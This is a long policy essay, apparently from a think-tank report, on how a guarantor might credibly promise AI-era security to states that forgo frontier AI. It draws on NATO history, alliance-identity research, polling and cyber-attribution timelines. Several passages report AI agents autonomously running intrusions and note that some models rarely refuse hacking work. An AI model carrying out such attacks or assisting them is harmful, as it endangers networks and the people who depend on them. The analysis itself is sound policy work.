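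The admiral's reasoning is also less persuasive for AI. A country with no enemies gains little from a nuclear weapon, but it could still use frontier AI in medicine, industry and government. The NPT let its members keep civilian nuclear power. An agreement to forgo frontier AI would have to separate the technology's military dangers from its civilian benefits, or states would have to give up some of each. Access to finished models could replace part of what they lost, so a state without serious enemies may want access and money more than protection.

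Carl Robichaud, writing in the magazine Asterisk, gives three reasons for nuclear restraint besides guarantees. Export controls and inspections made weapons harder to build, sanctions and the threat of force made the attempt more dangerous, and a norm against acquiring them gave governments confidence that their neighbors would abstain too. He thinks the norm may have mattered most. Similar measures could do much to encourage restraint in AI, but the nuclear versions took about three decades to become strong, and the norm drew on what people had learned about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

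Even some of the cases without a guarantee are less clear than they look. Neutral Sweden seriously explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then gave up the idea without joining an alliance. But it had secretly prepared for military cooperation with NATO countries, and its leaders had some reason to expect American help in a war with the Soviet Union.

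## What shared identity adds to a promise

Sweden could hope for American help without a treaty, perhaps partly because it was a Western democracy much like its NATO neighbors, Norway and Denmark. Most NATO members have both a treaty and this similarity to their allies. An AI security assurance to India or Indonesia would be backed by a treaty at most, so it matters how much of NATO's strength comes from what its members have in common.

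In 1957, the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues supplied the usual term, "security community," for a group of states that have stopped expecting war with one another. The members still quarrel, but they take it for granted that they will settle their disputes peacefully. Norway and Sweden mobilized against each other in 1905, when Norway left their union, but today neither plans for war with the other.

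A security community is different from an alliance, which is a promise to act together against someone else. The Soviet Union and the Western powers were allies against Germany without being a community. Norway and Sweden were a community throughout the Cold War, though only Norway was in NATO.

### The case for a community of democracies

Thomas Risse-Kappen, a German political scientist, argued in the 1990s that NATO grew out of a community of this kind. He noted that in 1945 the American economy was larger than all of Western Europe's combined, and only the United States had nuclear weapons. Britain and France still worked hard to keep the Americans in Europe. If governments simply feared the strongest state, the two countries should have leaned toward Moscow.

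He argues this is because governments predict how a state will behave abroad from how it treats people at home. A democracy settles domestic disputes through votes and compromise, so other democracies expect similar conduct from it, and it can point to its own institutions as evidence. The Soviet Union had no such evidence, and its suppression of political opponents in Poland and Romania suggested the opposite.

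Risse-Kappen also thought that democracies carried their domestic habits into the alliance. They consulted each other before deciding, and the stronger members were reluctant to use their strength against the weaker ones. He found that European allies influenced American policy even during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American leaders believed their country's most vital interests were at stake.

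Portugal fits this argument poorly. It was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO, and it owned the Azores, where the American military wanted bases. Greece and Turkey later stayed in NATO under military governments. Critics have also complained that scholars tend to assert the shared identity without measuring it.

### Why Asia got a different alliance

The United States built alliances in Asia at about the same time as NATO and against the same rival. In 1954 it helped found the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), whose treaty classed an attack on a member as a threat to peace and safety, not as an attack on all. SEATO had no unified command and no forces of its own. American officials even tried to discourage the name because it sounded like NATO. Elsewhere in Asia, the United States made separate pacts with individual countries.

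Hemmer and Katzenstein, in *Why is There No NATO in Asia?* (2002), find each practical explanation for the lack of an Asian NATO incomplete. The United States may have wanted to keep its freedom of action in Asia, but it gave some up in Europe. Asian governments feared a revived Japan, but Europeans had at least as much reason to fear Germany, and Washington pressed them to accept Germany anyway. The threat in Asia was more often insurgency than invasion, but the 1950 invasion in Korea led to a military buildup in NATO and no comparable alliance in Asia.

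Hemmer and Katzenstein conclude that identity was part of the reason American officials treated Europe and Asia differently. Officials regarded Europeans as roughly equal members of a community with a common religion and democratic values, and so trusted them with the influence a joint alliance would give them. They regarded Asians as alien and in important ways inferior, and some invoked race openly. Hemmer and Katzenstein call the evidence for the sources of these attitudes sketchy. They also argue that identity worked together with power and threat, since officials expected Europe to recover its strength and Southeast Asia to stay weak. *European integration Asian subordination* (Hatch, 2021) likewise combines cultural identity with political power.

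Latin America fits the theory less well. Few officials in Washington thought of Latin Americans as equals, yet in 1947, two years before NATO, the United States joined the Rio Treaty, under which an armed attack on one American state counts as an attack on all. *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?* (Acharya, 2005) attributes the absence of an Asian NATO to a norm against collective defense that Asian governments had developed themselves. If that is right, some states that an AI assurance is meant to attract would reject a NATO-style arrangement no matter how warmly the guarantor felt about them.

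The North Atlantic identity was partly a political invention. When the Senate debated the American commitment to Europe, Henry Cabot Lodge Jr. doubted that two continents 3,000 miles apart could be one region. Ernest Bevin, Britain's foreign secretary, had promoted the idea of a "North Atlantic" system because Americans were wary of joining a European one. Perhaps diplomats could promote a similar shared identity for AI. Hemmer and Katzenstein cite psychological experiments in which people favored members of their own group even when the groups were arbitrary, although Bevin was working with countries that had just fought a war together.

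### What identity might do for a promise

Shared identity could help a promise in several ways, and an AI assurance doesn't need them all equally.

Shared identity can make another country's strength look less threatening. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) found that Americans and Britons were less willing to support a military strike on a democracy than on an otherwise identical autocracy. Respondents saw the democracy as less of a threat, and more of them thought attacking it would be wrong.

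Britain's behavior in the 1940s suggests that such trust has limits. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is probably the closest historical parallel to one country gaining a decisive lead in AI, and Britain responded by seeking a closer alliance. But Bevin, who championed the Atlantic community, also insisted in 1946 that Britain build its own bomb. He trusted the Americans enough to want them in Europe, though not enough to go without a British weapon, and a forgoing state would have to go without the AI equivalent.

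Identity may also make it easier to share secrets. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have exchanged intercepted communications since soon after the Second World War, in an arrangement now known as the Five Eyes. A guarantor of AI security would have similar secrets to share, such as software flaws its models have found and the capabilities of its unreleased systems.

Shared interests seem to matter at least as much as shared identity. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, although British scientists had helped to develop the bomb. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite. In the 1980s the United States and communist China, which had little in common besides their opposition to the Soviet Union, jointly ran listening posts in western China to monitor Soviet missile tests.

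Finally, voters may be more willing to pay to defend people they think of as their own. This matters for a positive assurance because a democratic guarantor must fund the defense and accept the risk of retaliation. But helping to defend a foreign network puts few soldiers in danger, so an AI assurance might need less public support than a promise to fight Russia.

An AI assurance depends most on the guarantor appearing harmless. A guarantor can arrange help and intelligence sharing case by case, but the forgoing state lives every day with the guarantor's AI systems, which keep improving and could be used against it. NATO members have mostly not had this worry about the United States, and they never had to write a clause to remove it.

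### What voters will defend

Public opinion is the part of the argument that researchers can test directly, because they can describe the same country with and without a treaty. Tomz, Weeks and Bansak (2023), in *How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support*, surveyed about 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries in May and June 2022. They asked each voter to imagine a Russian attack on Bosnia or Georgia and another on Finland or Sweden, all of which were then outside the alliance. A random draw decided whether each country had joined NATO before the attack. The voters said whether their own country should defend it by force.

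| Country attacked | Support if outside NATO | Support if in NATO | Effect of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 45% | 74% | 29 points |
| Bosnia or Georgia | 36–38% | about 70% | 32–33 points |
| Finland or Sweden | 53–55% | about 79% | about 25 points |

(The 79 percent and the 25 points follow from the other averages.)

Voters were more willing to defend Bosnia inside NATO than Sweden outside it. Without a treaty, support for defending Finland and Sweden was about 17 points higher than for Bosnia and Georgia, and NATO membership roughly halved that gap. The 17-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of shared values, because voters see Finland and Sweden as more democratic, but the two countries would also take fewer resources to defend, and their loss would matter more to the rest of Europe.

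In experiments on Americans, Tomz and Weeks (2021), in *Military Alliances and Public Support for War*, found that alliances raised public support for intervention most when intervention was costly, the stakes were low and the victim was not a democracy. People worried about their country's reputation and felt a moral obligation to keep its word. These results are encouraging for a state that wants protection from a guarantor unlike itself.

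But NATO membership may itself signal that a country is "one of us". In Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?*, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondrej Rosendorf avoided this problem by not naming the country under attack. They surveyed nationally representative samples in six countries and varied whether the victim was an ally, whether it was a democracy, how much was at stake and how costly it would be to help. A treaty raised support for intervention most in Britain, followed by the United States, Russia and China, and least in India and Brazil. So the effect doesn't depend on NATO's name, though it is weaker outside NATO, perhaps partly because Chinese and Indian respondents were already fairly willing to help a country with no treaty.

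Polls about real countries are consistent with this. *Americans largely support using US troops to defend allies*, a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey taken during Israel's war in Gaza, found that only 43 percent favored sending troops to defend Taiwan from a Chinese invasion, 42 percent to defend Israel from Iran, and 29 percent to help Ukraine. None of the three has a defense treaty with the United States. All three hold competitive elections, and many American politicians describe them as sharing American values, but this was not enough to win majority support for sending troops. Fear of fighting China and disapproval of the war in Gaza probably lowered the first two figures.

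The evidence is thinner for cyberattacks. In December 2022, researchers asked 1,424 Americans about a destructive cyber operation, either by Russia against Britain or by China against Japan. Reminding people of the American defense commitment raised their support for cyber retaliation, but not for conventional force. Respondents supported cyber retaliation more for Britain than for Japan, which could reflect affinity with Britain, anger at Russia during the war in Ukraine, or caution about China. Those who knew more about cybersecurity did not distinguish between the two allies. Average support for cyber retaliation was 3.37 on a six-point scale, slightly below the midpoint.

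Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, and in a real crisis politicians would be telling voters what to think. The University of Georgia's *Defense treaties affect support of military action* describes an experiment in which details of the treaty with South Korea made Americans of every political affiliation more willing to defend the country and accept casualties. But *Alliance commitment in an era of partisan polarization* (2023) reports four experiments in which Republicans consistently supported South Korea less than Democrats did, and appeals to partisan identity could shift opinion considerably. In a crisis, American voters' party identity may influence them more than any identity they share with the ally.

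### Allies with little in common

The many American partnerships with authoritarian governments support the view that interests explain alliances. The United States signed its treaty with South Korea in 1953, when the authoritarian Syngman Rhee led the country, and kept troops there through decades of mostly military rule. It had a defense pact with Taiwan while Taiwan was under martial law. In 1990 it sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to protect Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy with which it had no defense treaty, and then to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

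A recent American promise to Qatar looks rather like an AI assurance. In October 2025, after Israel bombed a building in Doha, President Trump signed an executive order declaring that the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to American peace and security. Qatar is a monarchy that hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East. The order's wording is closer to SEATO's than to NATO's, and a later president could revoke it unilaterally.

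These cases show that a guarantor can promise, and sometimes deliver, protection to a country it doesn't identify with. But each partner had something the guarantor wanted for as long as the arrangement lasted, whether a front line, an airfield or oil. Taiwan lost its treaty when Washington decided it needed Beijing more, even though Taiwan had become no less like the United States. A forgoing state mainly offers its restraint, which a guarantor may value less once its own lead in AI is secure.

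The interest explanation also doesn't easily explain why NATO expanded after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Many supporters of that explanation had expected the alliance to break up. Shared identity is one possible reason it expanded instead. Another is that the organization already existed and was still useful, and new members had their own reasons to fear Russia.

### The strains of 2025 and 2026

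If shared identity makes an ally's strength look harmless, that effect seems to have faded for many Europeans. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, polled 19,481 people in 15 European countries, and Jyllands-Posten's *Undersøgelse* (2026) reported in June that only one in ten considered the United States an ally. No country had a majority that expected the Americans to defend it if attacked. The share was 37 percent in Poland, the most trusting of the 15, 20 percent in Denmark and 12 percent in Spain. CBS News' *Just 1 in 10 Europeans now view the U.S. as an ally* (2026) noted that a growing number saw the United States as a rival or an adversary, especially in Denmark, France, Spain and Switzerland. The Danish result is unsurprising after the dispute over Greenland.

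The doubt is mutual. *Atacurile lui Trump la adresa NATO au efecte* (Cochino, 2026) reports on a NATO poll, obtained by Politico, in which fewer than half of Americans believed that the alliance would help them if they were attacked. Yet the allies have invoked Article 5 only once, to help the United States after the attacks of September 2001.

Both polls measured what people expect from others, not what they would do themselves. The think tank's surveys have also usually offered "necessary partner" as an alternative to "ally", so many of the other nine in ten may be wary without being hostile. The six-country experiment provides better evidence of a change in willingness. Charles University's article of the same title compares its results with earlier ones and concludes that alliances used to affect American opinion much more strongly, particularly among Republicans. The size of the drop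 is uncertain because the experiments differed, but the conclusion fits the 2022 finding by Tomz and colleagues that membership raised support for defending a country by 35 points among voters who strongly valued NATO, and by less among those who doubted it.

One reading is that the shared identity is fading, and that NATO will weaken as governments come to share their voters' views. Another is that identity never mattered as much as its theorists believed, since the alliance still has its commands, joint plans and Article 5 even though so few Europeans call the United States an ally. American presidents since Eisenhower have pressed Europeans to spend more on defense, but threatening to take an ally's territory goes beyond that normal friction.

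The first reading seems more convincing for harmlessness, and the second for the rest. Danes changed their view of American power within about a year, although what that power could do had not changed and both countries were still democracies. This counts against the theory that democratic institutions alone are reassuring, and even more against relying on that theory in an AI assurance. The joint institutions have lasted better than the friendly feeling. A state would want both a guarantor's friendship and its signature on detailed commitments, but if it had to choose, it should probably take the signed commitments.

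### Paying for the missing trust

Allies who trust each other can accept loose wording. Article 5 lets each NATO member decide what help is necessary, and for most of the alliance's history this has worried members less than it would worry a country without that trust. Thailand, a member of SEATO, wanted a stronger assurance. In 1962 the United States and Thailand's foreign minister issued a joint statement that the American obligation was "individual as well as collective", so that the United States could help Thailand without first getting the other members' agreement.

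A forgoing state with few ties to its guarantor should ask for similar precision. In two survey experiments with American adults, support for military intervention fell significantly when the president and opposition leaders agreed that an alliance did not legally require sending troops. This legal argument was more persuasive than an appeal to the national interest. If an AI assurance specified the help owed, such as a team of engineers and access to defensive models within a set time, leaders would find it harder to argue that they had no legal duty to provide it. The guarantor will resist because it wants the same discretion that American negotiators wanted in 1949.

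Precise terms can replace much of what shared identity adds to a positive assurance. For a negative assurance, the substitute has to be monitoring. Suppose a country that trusts its guarantor sees a 1 percent chance that the guarantor is secretly preparing to use AI against it, while a country without that trust sees a 10 percent chance. If inspectors who would catch such preparations half the time find none, the second country's estimate falls only to about 5 percent. To bring it down to 1 percent, the inspectors would need to be able to catch about 91 percent of them.

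No existing method of inspecting another country's AI comes close to that, because a guarantor could easily hide an unrestricted model or retrain a restricted one. Inspection would also have to continue for as long as the promise did, since a clean result one year is little evidence of what the next government will do. Without shared identity, a guarantor therefore has to do more to make a promise to help believable, though an interested guarantor could probably do enough. No guarantor can currently do enough to make a promise not to attack believable to a state that starts out suspicious and has a frontier program worth keeping.

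## How fast help must arrive

A promise that specifies the help owed also needs a deadline. A guarantor's promise to send engineers within two days helps a lot against an attack that unfolds over a month, but almost not at all against one that ends in an afternoon. The North Atlantic Treaty requires only that allies help "forthwith". This was good enough for most of NATO's history, because an army preparing to invade has to gather near a border, where satellites and spies can see it. An attack using software needs no such visible buildup.

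### The steps of a NATO response

A joint response to a cyberattack on a NATO member has five steps. The victim has to notice the attack. It then has to establish, alone or with help from other governments, who was responsible. It consults the other members in the North Atlantic Council. All 32 members must agree that the attack activates Article 5, and they have set no public threshold for when one does. Each government then chooses what to contribute.

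The allies have gone through the whole process only once, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, which were not cyberattacks. Detection took minutes. On the evening of 12 September, about 30 hours after the first plane hit, the Council agreed that Article 5 would apply if the attack turned out to have come from abroad. NATO's secretary general confirmed that Article 5 applied on 2 October, after American officials briefed the Council on their evidence against al-Qaeda. Two days later the allies agreed to eight measures that the United States had requested, including shared intelligence and the use of ports and airfields. NATO radar aircraft left to help patrol American skies on 9 October, four weeks after the attack.

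The delay did little harm, because the hijackings had ended within a morning and the United States started bombing Afghanistan on 7 October without waiting for NATO's aircraft. The Council can act faster when a case is urgent. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Council met the same day and activated defense plans that allowed commanders to move troops. The allies could act within hours because they had written those plans beforehand and already knew who had invaded.

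Cyberattacks are harder to notice and trace. After the attack on Albania in July 2022, American investigators found that Iranian hackers had entered the government's network about 14 months before they began destroying data.

### How long attribution takes

On 27 June 2017, attackers hid destructive software in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used. The software, later called NotPetya, spread by itself from machine to machine, and one large Ukrainian bank lost its network in 45 seconds. It soon reached companies in NATO countries, including the Danish shipping line Maersk. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. Britain and the United States did so on 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack.

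NotPetya was not unusually slow, as other well-known attacks show.

| Attack | Date | Public attribution | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, an American film studio | 24 November 2014 | United States blames North Korea, 19 December 2014 | 25 days |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Britain and the United States blame Russia, 15 February 2018 | 233 days |
| Winter Olympics in South Korea | 9 February 2018 | Britain and the United States blame Russia, 19 October 2020 | 983 days |
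| Viasat, a satellite network used in Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | European Union, Britain and the United States blame Russia, 10 May 2022 | 75 days |
| Albanian government | 15 July 2022 | Albania blames Iran, 7 September 2022 | 54 days |

Some of this delay is political. American newspapers reported that the CIA had reached its conclusion about NotPetya in November 2017, three months before the public statement. Governments wait to protect their sources, win allies' support or prepare sanctions. A guarantor willing to act on private evidence could avoid that delay, but the state it protects would have to take its word about who was responsible.

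The rest of the delay comes from the difficulty of identifying attackers, and attackers can add to it. The Russian hackers who disrupted the Olympics, for example, planted clues that pointed to North Korea. AI seems likely to make identification harder still. Investigators have traditionally recognized groups by the tools they reuse, but Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that analysts increasingly see hackers build new malicious software for each target.

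Shared tools also make it harder to tell who is behind an attack. The best-known example is ARTEX, a free automated hacking program that a developer released in July 2026 for authorized security tests. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Most of the attackers' copies that analysts examined ran on Chinese AI models, which are cheap and rarely refuse such work, so a Chinese model is weak evidence of a Chinese attacker. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that when the FBI warned on 5 December 2026 about a wave of AI-enabled attacks, it did not say who was responsible.

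### How quickly AI-enabled attacks move

The most quoted official warning about speed is in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), published in June by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries: "The timeline is not years, it is months." This refers to how soon the agencies expected frontier AI to transform both attack and defense. The quote gives no figure for how long an attack lasts.

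The Australian Signals Directorate's summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in 2025 that attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of their disclosure and that AI would almost certainly shorten that time further.

ARTEX is a penetration testing framework in which AI agents turn a goal described in ordinary language into commands and carry them out. Some attackers using it have gone from choosing a target to privileged access, roughly the control that a system's administrator has, in under three hours, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026). This is the best official figure for a single break-in, but it describes some of the faster cases, and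 the FBI took it from another source. The alert adds that these attacks create a lot of suspicious traffic, but move so fast that defenders have little time to coordinate before the attacker is finished.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that the criminal intruders it saw in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to go from entering a network to spreading through it. The fastest took 51 seconds. There are no official figures, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and its customers may not be typical. Its average also predates the current tools, so today's could well be lower. A CrowdStrike analyst described to Johnson a more recent attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, in which an AI agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

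The FBI describes ARTEX as needing minimal human involvement once someone has set the objective. The FBI's December alert, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), calls the wider trend "largely automated" but gives no percentage. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a presidential order tells American agencies to use for AI.) Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated in November 2025 that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work in a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign against about 30 organizations, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Agents have improved a great deal in the year since that estimate.

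Official accounts of how common these attacks are changed quickly in 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC's chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents on 3 November, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws. Three weeks later, NCSC officials reported a marked rise since September. In early December the American cybersecurity agency CISA disclosed that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure.

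None of these attacks came close to defeating a country. Administrator-level control of one company's network is far less than control of a national power grid, and a coordinated attack on a whole state would probably take weeks or months to prepare. But attackers could prepare in secret, as in Albania, and the agents can work on many targets at once. One group that used ARTEX compromised a cloud backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers. A guarantor can start to help only once the defenders notice something wrong, which may be very late if the attack was prepared in secret.

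### Both processes on one timeline

The timeline below shows both the attack and the official response in hours since the attack began. The response times come from the 2001 decision and two later attributions, because no single cyberattack has led to every step of an official response.

| Hours since the attack began | AI-enabled intrusion in 2026 | Governments and NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | The attacker finds a forgotten key or an unprotected entry point | |
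| Less than 3 | The attacker has administrator-level control, in some of the faster cases | |
| About 30 | | The Council provisionally applies Article 5 (2001) |
| 504 (21 days) | | The Council confirms its decision (2001) |
| 672 (28 days) | | The first NATO aircraft leave (2001) |
| 1,296 (54 days) | | Albania blames Iran (2022) |
| 5,592 (233 days) | | Britain and the United States blame Russia for NotPetya (2018) |

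The attacker gained administrator-level control within about the first three hours of the 21 days before confirmation.

Practicing together would narrow the gap somewhat. *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes a three-day exercise in Poland in which Ukrainian specialists attacked the power supply, flood defenses and banks of an imaginary country. They also spread AI-generated messages to undermine trust in its government. The NATO teams protected critical infrastructure in two of three scenarios. But the Ukrainians worked faster, and the defenders, some of whom had joined remotely from their home countries, struggled to coordinate across time zones.

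An AI assurance would have one advantage in speed, because it might involve only two governments. Suppose each government has a 95 percent chance of reaching a decision within two hours, independently of the others. The chance that all 32 NATO governments do so is about 19 percent, while the chance that both a guarantor and one forgoing state do so is about 90 percent. A bilateral promise therefore avoids much of the delay that consensus causes in NATO.

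Faster decisions help only if the defense can also act in time. Suppose an attack does lasting damage after three hours. If the victim notices it after 30 minutes, and defensive software already in place needs 20 minutes to shut the intruder out, the two governments have 2 hours and 10 minutes to decide. If the guarantor has to fly in a team, which takes 12 hours, even an instant decision is too late. If the attack needs only 45 minutes, the software will also be too late unless detection or removal is faster, and even then there is hardly any time to ask a minister. A promise to stop such an attack therefore has to rely on systems that are already running and have been authorized in advance to act.

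### Authority given in advance

NATO already gives such authority for attacks that could be over before its Council decides how to respond. Its members keep fighter aircraft ready to take off within minutes, without waiting for the Council. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland overnight. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down several, and the Council met to consult later that day.

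NATO has also faced the risk of a quick defeat on land. In RAND Corporation war games in 2014 and 2015, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 60 hours. In June 2022 Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, complained that under NATO's plans Russia could overrun the country and the allies would liberate it only after 180 days. The allies agreed that month to strengthen their forces in the east, and Germany later began to station a brigade permanently in Lithuania. NATO has thus had the same weakness as an AI assurance, and has reduced it by putting defenders in place early.

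A cyber version of this remedy has the advantage that defenders can shut out an intruder without knowing who it is. Attribution and any decision about Article 5 or its equivalent can come later. In its December alert, the FBI recommends the same approach for ordinary organizations, with systems that automatically cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines, and security staff who review the event afterward.

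British officials are more cautious about going further. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's software often gets no clear signal of success and acts on the live systems it is supposed to protect, so a bad firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that autonomous defense can't yet be relied on. The NCSC is nevertheless building Cyber Shield, a system intended to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

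Automated weapons have already killed allies. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery running largely on automatic mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The battery's operators had very little time to question the computer's classification, as is usual when a system acts faster than people can think.

The FBI and Chismon disagree less than they seem to, because they have different actions in mind. The NCSC's guidance suggests judging automation by its reach and impact, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the result is and whether someone can reverse it. Canceling one stolen password is suitable for automation by all five criteria. Several of them count against automatically disconnecting a power station, so an official on duty should probably make that decision, under rules both governments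 have agreed on beforehand.

Disabling the attacker's computers in another country is riskier still, because attackers often work through machines that belong to someone else. The FBI warns that an internet address attackers used last month may now belong to a harmless service. Japan's 2025 active cyber defense law offers one way to manage this risk. The police and the armed forces can disable servers used in an attack, but they normally need an independent body's approval first. In an emergency, they can act and inform that body afterward. An AI assurance could use similar rules for its more drastic measures.

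Both sides would have to give up some control. The guarantor would have to accept that its systems might be fighting a foreign power before its president knew. The forgoing state would have to let those systems act inside its networks and accept the risks. NATO members, who defend their own networks, have mostly avoided the second concession.

### Punishment can come later

A guarantor might reply that it doesn't need to stop every attack. Political scientists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades an attacker that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that the punishment will outweigh the gain. Punishment can deter even if it is slow. Submarines with nuclear missiles deter a surprise attack because they would survive it, and they would deter it just as well if they took a week to fire. If attackers believed that an AI guarantor would certainly find and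 punish them, NATO's timetable would be fast enough.

This is a good reply for most attacks, and it explains how NATO has lived with slow attribution. It fails when the attacker's expected loss from punishment is smaller than its gain from the attack. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 units from an attack and lose 40 if punished. If it expects a 50 percent chance of being identified and punished, its expected loss is 20, and it has good reason to hold back. If better disguise reduces that chance to 20 percent, its expected loss falls to 8, which is less than it would gain by attacking.

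The guarantor could respond by raising the punishment to 60, which brings the expected punishment to 12. But a heavier punishment is more dangerous if it falls on the wrong country, so a government that is only fairly sure who attacked will hesitate to impose it, and the attacker knows this. A rival could also frame another country, as the hackers who attacked the Olympics tried to do, in the hope that the guarantor would punish that country instead.

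Punishment also fails if the first attack is decisive. An attack that cripples the guarantor's forces may leave it little to punish with. This is unlikely against a leading AI power with nuclear submarines, but a middle power is much easier to overwhelm. If an attacker took control of a small country's communications, payments and government records within a day and installed leaders who asked the guarantor to stay out, the guarantor could still retaliate, but it would be risking war for a government that no longer existed. De Gaulle doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris, and that doubt would apply with more force here because the ally would already have fallen.

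A guarantor that protects many states would still have some reason to retaliate, since the others would be watching. The attacker may believe this and hold back. But Kallas's complaint applies here too, because a country that has lost control of its institutions for six months gets limited comfort from knowing that someone was punished for it.

Helping with repairs is less urgent than stopping an attack but more urgent than punishing the attacker. In December 2023 a Russian attack destroyed core systems at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telecom operator, and cut off about 24 million users. The company restored most services in just over a week. Engineers who arrived two days into such an outage would still have been useful. A guarantor working on roughly NATO's present timetable could therefore keep a promise to help rebuild, provided the victim's government is still running the country when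 the engineers arrive.

### Better locks

The stronger objection is that most states don't need outside help against attacks like these. NCSC officials wrote in November that organizations could have prevented "nearly everything" the agency had seen by following good security practice. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. The tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though the officials warn that future versions may be stealthier.

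If that holds, the length of the NATO process matters much less, because an attacker who can't get in can't benefit from a three-hour head start. It also supports the self-help required by Article 3, which a forgoing state could practice without frontier AI. The state would need to install updates promptly, remove old systems from the internet and give each account only the access it needs. Much of this work is tedious but costs little compared with a frontier AI program.

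Defenses that stop nearly everything still let some attacks through, and automation can increase that number. Suppose a country has 500 essential organizations whose defenses stop 98 percent of serious attempts. If each organization faces one attempt a year, attackers succeed 10 times. If cheap agents raise this to ten attempts each, attackers succeed 100 times without becoming more skilled.

The NCSC was also describing the attacks it had seen, many of which came from people using free tools and cheap models. A middle power has more to fear from a leading AI power using its best unreleased systems. Anthropic said in the spring of 2026 that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Nobody can install an update for a flaw that the software's maker hasn't discovered. On 1 December, the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber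 capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The test contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing updates within hours.

Good practice therefore protects better against today's common attacks than against the rare ones for which a state would most want a guarantor. But it does suggest that a guarantor's help would be most useful before an attack. Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Most other countries had to wait for access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns middle powers that siding with the United States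 or China would not guarantee them access to the best models in a crisis, and recommends that they build joint rapid response teams of their own.

An AI assurance could fill that gap with a promise of early access. Before releasing a model with new hacking abilities, or using one itself, the guarantor would give the forgoing state several weeks with it to find and fix the flaws it could exploit. Nobody would need to attribute an attack or convene a council, and the state could easily tell whether the access had come on time. But a model can only find the flaws in a country's power grid or tax system if someone lets it examine those systems.

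## What the protector must be allowed to see

To find the flaws in a country's power grid before an attacker does, a guarantor needs standing access, which is permission for its people or software to work inside that country's systems before any attack occurs. NATO made its cyber pledge without asking its members for any such access.

### How NATO manages without it

Under a 2014 agreement, NATO defends its own network and its members defend theirs. Christian Lifländer, who led NATO's cyber defense section, explains in AFCEA's *NATO Expands Cybersecurity Activities* that members supply most of NATO's soldiers but not its cyber defenders.

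Allies help each other mainly by exchanging technical clues. If Estonian analysts find a malicious program in a ministry, they can send their allies its digital fingerprint and the internet address it contacted. A Portuguese engineer can then search Portugal's own records for both. Portugal finds out whether it has the same intruder without telling Estonia anything about how its network is built.

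Lifländer says that malicious activity on NATO's network almost certainly appears on members' networks too. If one member searches its network carelessly, the intruder stays, and the other members can't check how well it searched. Members could fix this only by letting other governments search their networks.

### What AI-based defense needs

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, government defenders use the company's models to review software, investigate suspicious activity, confirm flaws, and develop and test fixes. Doing this work for a national electricity company would require four kinds of access.

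The model first needs source code, the instructions programmers write, so it can look for mistakes. ENISA, the European Union's cyber agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, recently used several frontier models to review 27 software projects. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent of them. An attacker who got that list before the repairs would have had about 84 confirmed flaws to try to exploit. An attacker who got only the code could run a model on it and produce a similar list.

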